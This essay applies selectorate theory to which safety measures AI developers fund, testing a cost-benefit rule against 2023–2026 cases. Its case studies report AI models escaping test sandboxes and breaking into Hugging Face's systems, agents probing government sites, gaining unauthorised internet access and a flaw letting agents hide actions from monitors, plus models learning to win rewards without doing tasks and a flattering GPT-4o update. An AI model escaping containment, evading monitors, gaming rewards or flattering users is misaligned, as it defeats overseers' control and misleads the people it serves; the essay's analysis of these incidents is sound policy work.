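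Unlike its engineers in 2023, OpenAI's users are not part of its coalition, because they cannot easily act together. The company would collapse if all of them left, but ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, most of whom have never met and want only a chatbot that works. If a million of them left in protest at something Altman had done, OpenAI would still have almost 99.9 percent of its users. The engineers had agreed on the leader they wanted, and more than 700 of them signed one letter within days.

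Large business customers are in a stronger position. A company that spends millions of dollars a year on Claude can tell Anthropic why it is thinking of leaving, and a few dozen such companies could coordinate if they had to. They have no vote, but they could make a chief executive pay attention, most likely over their own concerns, such as reliability, price and the security of their data.

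## Which safety measures would a small coalition in an AI developer be expected to fund?

No one seems to have published a prediction about AI safety budgets based on selectorate theory. The theory implies that a small coalition would favour some safety measures over others, but this inference is not an established finding.

Writers on AI have used the theory for other purposes. An online post, *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window*, predicts that political systems will favour smaller groups as AI reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the theory as the closest formal parallel to a different problem, in which an AI system weighs a whole population's welfare against a few people's power to override it.

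*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) comes closest to addressing the question of budgets. It examines which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reason to do, given the likely effects on each company's reputation, dealings with regulators and product usefulness. It analyses the incentives of each company as a whole, whereas selectorate theory focuses on what the people who can remove a company's leader would gain.

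### Sorting measures by who gains

Developer-protecting measures mainly benefit the company. The clearest example is securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals a copy can run the model without paying to develop it. User-protecting measures, such as safeguards for minors or users in distress, mainly benefit the people who use the product. Catastrophe-reducing measures, such as testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, lower the chance of a disaster that coalition members could not escape.

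Some measures fall between these groups because they protect people who have nothing to do with the company. A chatbot that refuses to write fraudulent messages mainly benefits the strangers who would have received them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets discipline companies better over accidents that hurt customers than over accidents that hurt third parties. Customers will pay less for a product they think is dangerous, but strangers who lose money to fraud weren't paying the developer in the first place.

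### The funding rule

Suppose that a measure costs the developer c and earns or saves it r. Let s be the share of the company that coalition members own, and let B be what they gain directly, apart from the value of their shares. The coalition gains from the measure if

B + s(r − c) > 0

Members bear only their share of the cost and get only their share of the return, but they keep all of B. The rule assumes that the leader can move rewards within the coalition, so only the members' total gain matters. It also assumes that money the developer doesn't spend stays in the company.

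Suppose a coalition of 20 people owns 30 percent of a developer, and each measure costs $100 million. Better weight security would save the company an expected $150 million in losses from theft, a net gain of $50 million. The coalition's share of that gain is $15 million, so the coalition funds the measure.

Safeguards for users would be worth $0.80 to each of 500 million people, or $400 million altogether. They would earn the company $40 million by keeping some users who would otherwise leave, which leaves a net cost of $60 million. The coalition would bear 30 percent of that, or $18 million, and its 20 members would gain at most $16 in total as users, so it would refuse to fund the safeguards.

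A measure against fraud could be even worse for the coalition, because some of the fraudsters are paying customers and blocking them might reduce the company's revenue by $10 million. The coalition would then lose $33 million by funding the measure, no matter how much it saved the victims.

In these examples, B is close to zero, so the result depends only on whether r is greater than c. A coalition of 20 or 20,000 members would make the same choices as an owner who cared only about profit. Selectorate theory adds to ordinary business reasoning only when members have a direct gain of their own or can take the company's money for themselves.

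In the second case, they would compare the measure with a bonus and fund it only if B + sr exceeded c. Weight security would bring them $45 million, less than a $100 million bonus, so they would refuse to fund even that. A coalition that could pay itself such a bonus without consequences would neglect its own company's safety as well as its users'.

### A disaster that would reach the coalition

A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the coalition's members and destroy the company they own, so they have a direct reason to pay for prevention. Their interest in preventing it is much like the encompassing interest of Olson's ruler.

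Suppose that the company is worth $1 trillion and that each member values their own life at $10 million. The 20 members have $300 billion in shares and $200 million in lives to lose, and their share of the measure's cost is $30 million. If the measure lowers the chance of disaster by Δ, they gain from it when

Δ × $300.2 billion > $30 million

The coalition therefore pays only if the measure lowers the chance of disaster by at least about 1 in 10,000. The world's 8 billion people, valuing their lives in the same way, have $80 quadrillion at stake, so for them a reduction of about 1 in 800 million would justify the full $100 million. A measure that lowered the chance by one in a million would be worth $80 billion to humanity but only about $300,000 to the coalition.

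The number of members hardly affects the result because shares make up nearly all of the coalition's stake. If the coalition instead had 5,000 members who together owned half the company, the threshold would be about 1 in 11,000. People this rich might value their lives at more than $10 million, but that also makes little difference. If the original 20 members each valued their lives at $1 billion, they would pay for a fall in risk of about 1 in 10,700.

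Concern for other people changes the result much more. Suppose each of the 20 members also values everyone's lives at $80 billion, a millionth of their total worth. That adds $1.6 trillion to the coalition's stake and lowers the threshold to about 1 in 63,000. This level of concern is modest, since such a member would still value their own life as much as a million strangers' lives. Once members care about others, the size of the coalition does matter. With 5,000 such members, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 8 million.

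Members' beliefs about the risk can matter as much as their concern for others. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If members put the risk at 1 in 100, they expect the measure to lower it by 1 in 1,000, and even the selfish coalition funds it. At 1 in 10,000, the expected reduction is only 1 in 100,000, and even the coalition with some concern for others refuses.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI catastrophes are, so a coalition could sincerely believe the risk is high or low. But people who think a technology is very dangerous may be less likely to start a company that builds it, and Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many startups. Coalition members may therefore put the risk lower than equally well-informed outsiders do.

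### Adding members, liability and seats for users

Enlarging the coalition does little for users if the new members have no more interest in user safety than the old ones. If 5,000 employees with a 50 percent stake replace the original 20 people with 30 percent, the coalition's loss from the user safeguards rises from $18 million to $30 million, while the employees gain about $4,000 as users.

| Measure and coalition | Members' direct gain (B) | Return to the company (r) | Coalition's net gain | Does the coalition fund it? |
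|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security, 20 members with 30% | about 0 | $150m | +$15m | Yes |
| User safeguards, 20 members with 30% | about 0 | $40m | −$18m | No |
| User safeguards, 5,000 employees with 50% | about 0 | $40m | −$30m | No |
| User safeguards with liability, 20 members with 30% | about 0 | $120m | +$6m | Yes |
| User safeguards with users' gains at full weight, 30% stake | $400m | $40m | +$382m | Yes |

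Liability can make the safeguards worth funding without changing the coalition. If users could sue, the safeguards would also save the company money on compensation. In the table, this raises the return from $40 million to $120 million, but any return above $100 million would be enough. The company would therefore fund the safeguards if it expected to pay users a little over 15 cents for each dollar of harm.

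Liability can also discourage a company from studying the dangers of its products. Delaney and colleagues point out that if a developer's research shows how its products might be unsafe, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent after an accident. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and would prevent $120 million in losses, but would add $30 million to the damages the company expects to pay. Its return would fall to $90 million, and the coalition would refuse to fund it.

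Courts have less influence over catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1/80,000 of the $80 quadrillion at stake in the earlier example. Smaller disasters can also exceed a company's means. Trout estimated in 2025 that a sudden liability of $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI startups but not the largest technology companies. Among the startups, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed the most likely to survive by raising more money, if the liability did not scare off their investors.

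One remedy is compulsory insurance. A developer that took precautions would pay lower premiums every year, so the precautions would save it money even if no disaster happened. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the question, favours a narrow requirement that covers catastrophic accidents. Ordinary policies probably cover most of the small accidents AI has caused so far, but they almost always exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The proposal depends on insurers being able to judge which precautions work, which is difficult for disasters that have never happened.

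Giving users' representatives seats in the coalition would raise B. If those representatives counted all $400 million of users' gains, the coalition would fund the safeguards. Even a representative who counted only 5 percent of those gains would add $20 million to B, enough to outweigh the $18 million loss. But this works only if the leader needs the representative's support. The German companies that gave workers a minority of board seats did not raise wages detectably, and shareholders could likewise outvote a lone director for users.

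Coalition members might also hold no shares. Their s is then zero, so a measure costs them nothing and they will support any that gives them even a small B. This is the reasoning for giving power to trustees without a financial stake, as Anthropic has done. A trustee who cares slightly about users would approve the safeguards in the example, though investors, suppliers and staff could still press her to change her mind.

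### Research that keeps researchers

Some of a developer's most valuable employees want to work on safety, or at least for a company that takes it seriously. Safety research can therefore reward them as interesting work rewards people in other jobs. It is a kind of club good for staff, even if its findings also benefit the public.

Suppose that a research programme, like the user safeguards, costs $100 million and would earn the company $40 million. But 200 researchers would each value the programme at $100,000 a year. If they belong to the coalition and its total stake is still 30 percent, B is $20 million, and the coalition gains $2 million by funding the research. If they are outside the coalition but would each accept $100,000 less in pay to have the programme, the company's return rises to $60 million. The coalition would then lose $12 million by funding the research, so it refuses.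 The leader therefore counts the full value that the researchers place on the programme if she needs their support, but only a fraction s of it if she merely employs them.

The calculation changes again if the 200 employees would leave without the programme. Suppose that replacing each of them would cost the company $400,000. Keeping them saves $80 million, which raises the programme's return to $120 million, so the coalition funds it whether or not the employees are members. Their threat to leave is believable because, as Trout notes, California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and much of the industry's workforce is there.

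If a developer funds safety research to recruit technical staff, it will tend to fund the topics that researchers find interesting or important. Delaney and colleagues give the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. They expect most customers not to notice progress in this field, but think impressive work would help a company recruit.

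A coalition that pays for research to keep its researchers has no reason to spend more than that requires, and would lose interest if the researchers became easy to replace. The company also might not act on what they find. A developer could be generous to a safety team that uses a small part of its computing power but resist one whose conclusions delay a profitable product, because the delay may cost much more.

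### When customers pay for safety

The prediction that a small coalition will neglect users depends on r being small, and it often isn't. Companies with a good reputation for safety attract customers and staff more easily. A business that wants a chatbot for its own customers will pay more for one that doesn't insult them.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost if the model behaves badly. In the paper's basic setup, the developer pays nothing for accidents, but it still invests in safety because it can charge the businesses more for a safer product.

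The developer doesn't collect the whole benefit, however. When businesses pay a subscription that rises with use by no more than the cost of running the model, the developer gets a share φ of what additional safety is worth to those businesses, where φ measures the developer's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that safeguards costing $100 million would save business customers $160 million. If φ is 0.5, the developer's return is $80 million, and a coalition with a 30 percent stake would lose $6 million by funding them. If φ is 0.7, the return is $112 million, and the coalition would gain $3.6 million.

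In the first case, the businesses could cover the whole cost and still gain $60 million. But each negotiates its own fee, and Tsoy finds that this kind of bargaining does not produce the extra payment. Competition is more helpful because each business, hoping to take sales from the others, invests more in making its own version of the model safe than would maximise the industry's profits.

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Its main measure of welfare also doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers. The model therefore gives good reason to expect developers to fix faults that cost their business customers money, but weaker reason to expect them to protect an unhappy teenager who uses a free chatbot.

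According to Trout's review of economic models, the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further a company's precautions tend to fall short of the efficient level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A small coalition would therefore be expected to fund safeguards against rude or obviously false answers much more readily than safeguards against, say, users slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot.

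### When rivals share the benefit or take the market

An accident at one AI developer can damage the reputation of them all. Trout compares this to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Suppose such an accident would cost each of five developers $100 billion, and any of them could spend $100 million to lower the chance of one by 1 in 2,000. A developer that did so would save itself an expected $50 million and the other four a total of $200 million. Each would refuse to spend the money alone, even though all five would profit if they agreed to spend it together.

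Safety research has the same problem when rivals can use its results for free. In both cases, the companies' owners as a group would gain if every company spent more. The underspending therefore comes from competition between companies, and it would remain even if every coalition were larger.

Competition can also raise c. The budget for testing a new model may be small compared with what the company loses if a rival releases first. In the catastrophe example, suppose testing also delays the release, and the delay adds a 1 percent chance of losing a tenth of the company's value. The expected loss is $1 billion, which raises the total cost from $100 million to $1.1 billion. The selfish coalition would then pay for testing only if testing reduced the chance of disaster by at least about 1 in 900.

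*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each developer may rationally cut its own safety spending to win a race, even though this makes a global disaster likely. The paper proposes that developers promise in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits. This would make winning less valuable and losing less painful, so each developer would have less reason to hurry. But a coalition that expects to win would give up a great deal by signing, and might refuse.

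### Sincere conviction

Delaney and colleagues note that wanting to reduce large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding all three companies they studied. They left such values out of their analysis because it was unclear how these would affect which research the companies chose, and because companies might care more about profit as the stakes grew. The funding rule can include these values in B.

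The coalition's members would need little conviction to reverse the decision about user safeguards. The coalition's loss of $18 million is $900,000 for each of its 20 members. In a company worth $1 trillion, each would own about $15 billion in shares, so the loss is 0.006 percent of their holding. Many people that rich would probably give up $900,000 to bring users $400 million of benefit, if they thought about it in those terms. They might be less willing if they faced a hundred such proposals a year.

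The leader's convictions matter too, since she could fund the safeguards and compensate the coalition for its loss with money she doesn't need to stay in power. At a company whose founder nobody can remove, the founder's beliefs should predict safety spending better than the number of supporters does.

Allowing for members' convictions makes the theory harder to test. If every unprofitable safety measure counts as evidence that somebody in the coalition cared about it, no pattern of spending could contradict the theory. A fair test needs evidence of those convictions from before the decision, such as what members said or gave up when safety required a sacrifice. Comparing measures that have similar costs and returns but protect different people would also help, since general goodwill should favour users and strangers as much as the company itself.

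### Measures that serve several groups

Many measures fall into more than one category. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more helpful. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted at the three companies, 31 were on improving human feedback. A coalition could fund this work for the revenue and protect users in the process.

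Other safety research can make a product less useful to customers. Limiting an AI system's tendency to acquire money, access or influence could reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but it might also make the system worse at long, complicated tasks that customers would pay for. The company could then lose revenue on top of the cost of the research.

Sorting each extra dollar of spending is often more useful than sorting whole measures. In the earlier example, the first $100 million of weight security saves the company $150 million by stopping ordinary thieves. Suppose that another $200 million would stop a hostile government but save the company only $120 million more. The coalition would lose $24 million on this second stage, so it would fund only the first, even if a model stolen by that government could threaten millions of people. A developer can therefore spend heavily on security and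 still not spend enough to protect the public.

Internal monitoring fits the funding rule least well, because it can also help a leader keep her job. A developer that keeps records of what its staff and AI systems do is more likely to catch a theft, or an AI system acting outside its instructions, before anyone gets hurt. But the same records can show a leader which employees are complaining, talking to regulators or organising against her. Monitoring is then also a form of coercive capacity, and she may want more of it than the rule implies.

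Staff in the coalition would have reason to object to monitoring, since their power depends partly on being able to organise a joint threat to leave. Who can see the records and whose conduct they cover therefore matter as much as how much the company spends. If the records include the leader's instructions to AI systems and an independent body can inspect them, monitoring can also protect the public from her. She has much less reason to pay for this kind of monitoring, even if it costs the same.

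## What have AI developers paid for, and does the pattern fit?

If the funding rule describes AI developers well, they will pay for their own security without much prompting, protect users mainly when customers, courts or regulators make it worthwhile, and pay to avert catastrophes only while that is fairly cheap. Developers seldom publish what a safety measure costs them, but the date they adopted it is usually public, and the events just before a decision can help explain why a company made it.

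### Protecting users and strangers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without parental controls. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI published its plans the same day, promised parental controls a week later and released them on 29 September. It also said it would estimate users' ages from how they used the chatbot and give minors a more restricted version, which it began doing widely in January 2026.

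The controls arrived about five weeks after the family sued and almost three years after the product's launch, so the cost of building them can hardly have been what delayed them. But the lawsuit may only have made OpenAI act sooner. In early August the company had already started reminding users to take breaks during long sessions, and had said it was consulting doctors about how the chatbot should respond to people in distress.

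Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, gave up more. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and two Texas families sued that December. Each time, the company announced new safeguards within days. On 29 October 2025 it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats within a month. By its own account, they made up less than a tenth of its users. Two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed a companion chatbot law that lets injured people sue. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors.

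If the company earned $5 a year from each of two million teenagers, the ban would cost it $10 million a year, and losing a single case over a child's death could cost more. Liability is enough to explain the decision, though the court papers may also have horrified the people who made it.

The limits on Grok, xAI's chatbot, mainly protected people who had never used it. Around New Year 2026, people were using Grok to undress real women and, in some cases, children in photos, and were posting large numbers of the resulting images on the social network X. The first response, on 9 January, was to restrict image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Later that day, X announced that Grok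 would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for any user. X also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

This case fits the prediction about as closely as a real case is likely to. The people in the pictures brought xAI no revenue, while some of the people making them were customers. The first restriction exempted subscribers, and the broader one came only after governments had acted. The block also depended on local law, as one would expect from a company responding to that law.

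Customers can sometimes do what courts and regulators did in these cases. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered people and praised obviously bad ideas. Users complained and shared examples, and on 28 April OpenAI began withdrawing the update, with no lawsuit or regulator involved. In its review, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in its trials liked it.

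In the earlier formula for customers who leave, q was high because anyone could see the flattery. But users do not always want the safer product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people demanded the old model back that the company restored it for subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after several lawsuits blamed the model for deaths and delusions.

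### Anthropic's security work

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training and paused work on most new product features. The company also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

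If each engineer costs Anthropic $1 million a year and spent three months on this, their time would have cost $37.5 million. Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, so the engineers' time would have cost less than half a day's revenue. The delayed features probably cost more, but outsiders can't tell how much.

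No lawsuit, law or public incident seems to have prompted the effort. Anthropic says it acted because Mythos, its newest model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its own use of AI agents had outgrown its old methods of monitoring them. One of Anthropic's models did gain unauthorised access to outside systems during a test that April, but nobody noticed for about three months, so the incident can't have prompted the April work. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

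So far the rule fits, since it predicts that a developer will protect its own property early and without being forced. The gap in this work also fits. Anthropic admits that it overlooked tests of its models, especially those that outside organisations ran for it. In July it reported three incidents in which models had reached real computer systems because a tester's supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet. The company had improved the protection of its weights and its customers' data months before it fixed the tests that endangered strangers. However, an honest oversight would have produced the same order, and people may be more likely to overlook dangers to other people.

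Another lapse seems more likely to have been a mistake than a decision to save money. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters already existed, and running them on these chats would presumably have cost little compared with developing them.

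Anthropic also spent time that spring on training problems. In February it discarded three days of Mythos training after seeing signs that the model was learning to win rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises, for about a month. It found faults in more than 10 percent of the environments. A model that cheats could be dangerous, but it is also a poor product for a business that wants working software, so these decisions fit customer demand and concern about catastrophe equally well.

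### Two promises that became expensive

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to a new team over four years. The team would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Nothing visible forced OpenAI to make this promise, which was consistent with its leaders' stated beliefs and also helped to recruit researchers who shared them.

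The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. A blog history, *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that May, from interviews with people who knew the team's work, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI published no figure for what the team received, so the size of the shortfall is not publicly known.

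The company gave up little by promising computing power before it had to allocate any. As demand for ChatGPT grew, each chip the safety team used was one the company couldn't use to serve customers or train its next product. In the rule, c rose while r stayed about the same. A coalition guided by money would have made the promise and then broken it, although one with sincere but moderate convictions might have done the same.

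Anthropic made a different promise in 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it adopted a new version without that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. No incident or lawsuit came just before the change, but the race had become closer. In July, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) described an assessment that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts".

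Anthropic still says it wants the industry to slow down together, and in an August post it called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible. After reading the company's stock market filing in October, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warns in the filing that new models could appear too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

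This is consistent, and it resembles the earlier example of five developers who would all profit from preventing an accident but would each refuse to pay alone. A company in that position would sincerely want a binding agreement, and would also lose little by asking for one it didn't expect to get.

### The pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and let the work resume piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It held back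 its largest planned training run for longer, and restarted it on 28 August after setting new security requirements.

A second reason for caution was that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule this out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The company denied that it was simply reacting to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

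OpenAI says that the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The only figure it gives is for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a model cost $100 to run, monitoring it would cost roughly another $20. The 20 percent that OpenAI promised in 2023 was a share of all the computing power it had secured, so the two figures are not comparable.

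The pause was also partial. Fortune (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model to reach the critical level of hacking ability.

OpenAI paused again that month. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the decision to agents that had probed government websites, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models. It ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day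 pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents test its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the live internet, which gave the company specific faults to repair. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Reporting it helped everyone who uses Brotli, including OpenAI's rivals, so a measure OpenAI took largely to protect itself also produced a small public good. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This helps strangers and may increase its legal risk, although hiding the incidents could have been even riskier.

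Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before training resumed, and it affected sales more directly than the pause in training did.

### Why would a small coalition agree to stop?

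The pauses are the hardest of these decisions to reconcile with the prediction. They delayed the work that the company's future income depends on, and part of the benefit went to people outside the company.

Even so, a coalition that cared only about its shares could have supported them. Suppose that a delay costs $1 billion and that another break-in like July's would cost $20 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and government restrictions. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a break-in by five percentage points, and after July a reduction of that size was easy to believe. If the only danger were a disaster that killed everyone, the selfish coalition in the previous section, which owns 30 percent of a $1 trillion company, would accept the same delay if it lowered the chance of that disaster by about 1 in 1,000.

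Government restrictions were a real possibility. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that on 12 June the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and that it lifted the ban on 30 June. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a second disaster would have come at a bad time.

The pause left customer products alone, which also made it the cheapest kind available. If OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT's main model for two weeks, that would have been much stronger evidence against the prediction.

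Some details favour conviction as the explanation for the pauses. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was therefore slowing down without a promise that its closest rival would do the same. Anthropic later disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so the companies differed less than they had seemed to, but neither made its pause conditional on the other's.

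OpenAI had also written most of its safety framework, including the critical threshold, by 2023, long before Astra, which is some evidence that its conviction predated the decision. But OpenAI announced alongside the decision that it was rewriting the framework, which makes it harder to test the company against the same standard next time.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 is the strongest evidence for conviction as a motive, because the company gave up income from a finished or nearly finished product. But an agent that exceeds its instructions could wreck a business customer's files as easily as a stranger's. Tsoy's model, in which a developer charges business customers more for a safer product, would therefore also predict the decision.

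### Pressure from staff

Technical staff are probably in OpenAI's coalition, and several senior people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left. Axios names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the team concerned with the company's mission. It also quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the pause worked partly as a benefit that kept essential supporters from leaving. But he is an outside observer, and Axios does not say why the senior people left.

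In the summer of 2026, people at the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for coordination over the speed of AI development. It asked for an agreement between companies, whereas the staff letter that brought Altman back in 2023 threatened mass resignation. Anthropic says that some of its senior leaders signed the 2026 letter alongside many of its employees, so it is poor evidence that either group was putting pressure on the other. On 8 September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in the same week that the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

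On 1 October, the day training resumed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company had begun looking for a leak after a September article described Astra's internal design, which was said to make the model's reasoning less visible. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

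OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI says that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had been pressing for more cooperation with outsiders on safety and had warned colleagues about designs that could make AI systems harder to understand.

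Whichever account is right, OpenAI accepted the loss of three safety researchers in a dispute over the secrecy of its designs. This is consistent with staff having power only when they act together. The company could replace three people, but not the more than 700 who threatened to leave in 2023. The episode also illustrates how security work that protects trade secrets can discourage employees from talking to outsiders, whatever its purpose.

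The rule implies that a leader has little reason to pay for monitoring that outsiders can inspect, yet Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to allow some outside inspection. Anthropic agreed in October to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and tools, but not to its model designs. In a pilot at OpenAI, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. METR also says OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish.

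This is modest evidence against the prediction. Inspectors cost much less than delaying a model and can reassure investors, but they can also embarrass a leader, as the OpenAI pilot did.

### How much can outsiders measure?

There seem to be no comparable figures for developers' safety staff or budgets. Anthropic gives a number of engineers (150), while OpenAI gives a share of monitored computing (20 percent). Statements in newsletters and interviews can be less precise. For example, The Deep View reported Altman as saying that OpenAI had moved a "significant amount" of computing power and researchers to alignment and monitoring, which could mean 2 percent or 20 percent.

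Even accurate spending figures would not measure how much protection the spending provides. Anthropic says in its later review of the July incidents that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A company could double its audit budget and still miss such misbehaviour.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index that grades developers twice a year. In the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh, and no company earned an A in any category. All nine failed on preparation for existential threats.

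The index came out before most of the pauses. It relies on public material and on a questionnaire that xAI and three other companies did not answer, so it measures openness as well as safety. Still, it ranked Meta and xAI three places apart, even though each has a leader nobody can remove. On this evidence, a coalition of one does not determine how much a developer does about safety. The founder's beliefs, the company's customers and the law may also matter.

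### Which explanations survive?

| Decision | Known cost or effort | Who gained most | What came just before | Does the prediction fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise of computing power, July 2023 | 20% promised; amount delivered unknown | Everyone | Nothing visible | Not the promise, but the outcome |
| Withdrawal of flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Probably small | Users | Users' complaints | Yes |
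| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | Arrived about five weeks after a lawsuit | Users | A lawsuit | Yes |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Service to under 10% of users | Users | Lawsuits, a new law and a bill | Yes |
| Limits on Grok's images, January 2026 | Some customers' use of the product | Strangers | National bans and investigations | Yes |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause, February 2026 | None; it avoids a cost | Anthropic | Closer competition | Yes |
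| Anthropic's security work, April 2026 | About 150 engineers and most new features | Anthropic and its customers | Nothing visible | Yes |
| OpenAI's first pause, July to August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | OpenAI and strangers | The Hugging Face break-in | Partly |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI and strangers | Further unauthorised activity by agents | Partly |
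| GPT-6.1 Astra's shelved release, September 2026 | Lost or delayed sales | Customers and strangers | Failed internal tests | Hard to say |

Most of the decisions fit the pattern, but nearly all of them also fit a simpler explanation, that companies do what is profitable. Legal risk explains the protection of teenagers, government pressure explains the limits on Grok, and customer demand explains the withdrawal of the flattering update. These explanations don't depend on how many people can remove the chief executive.

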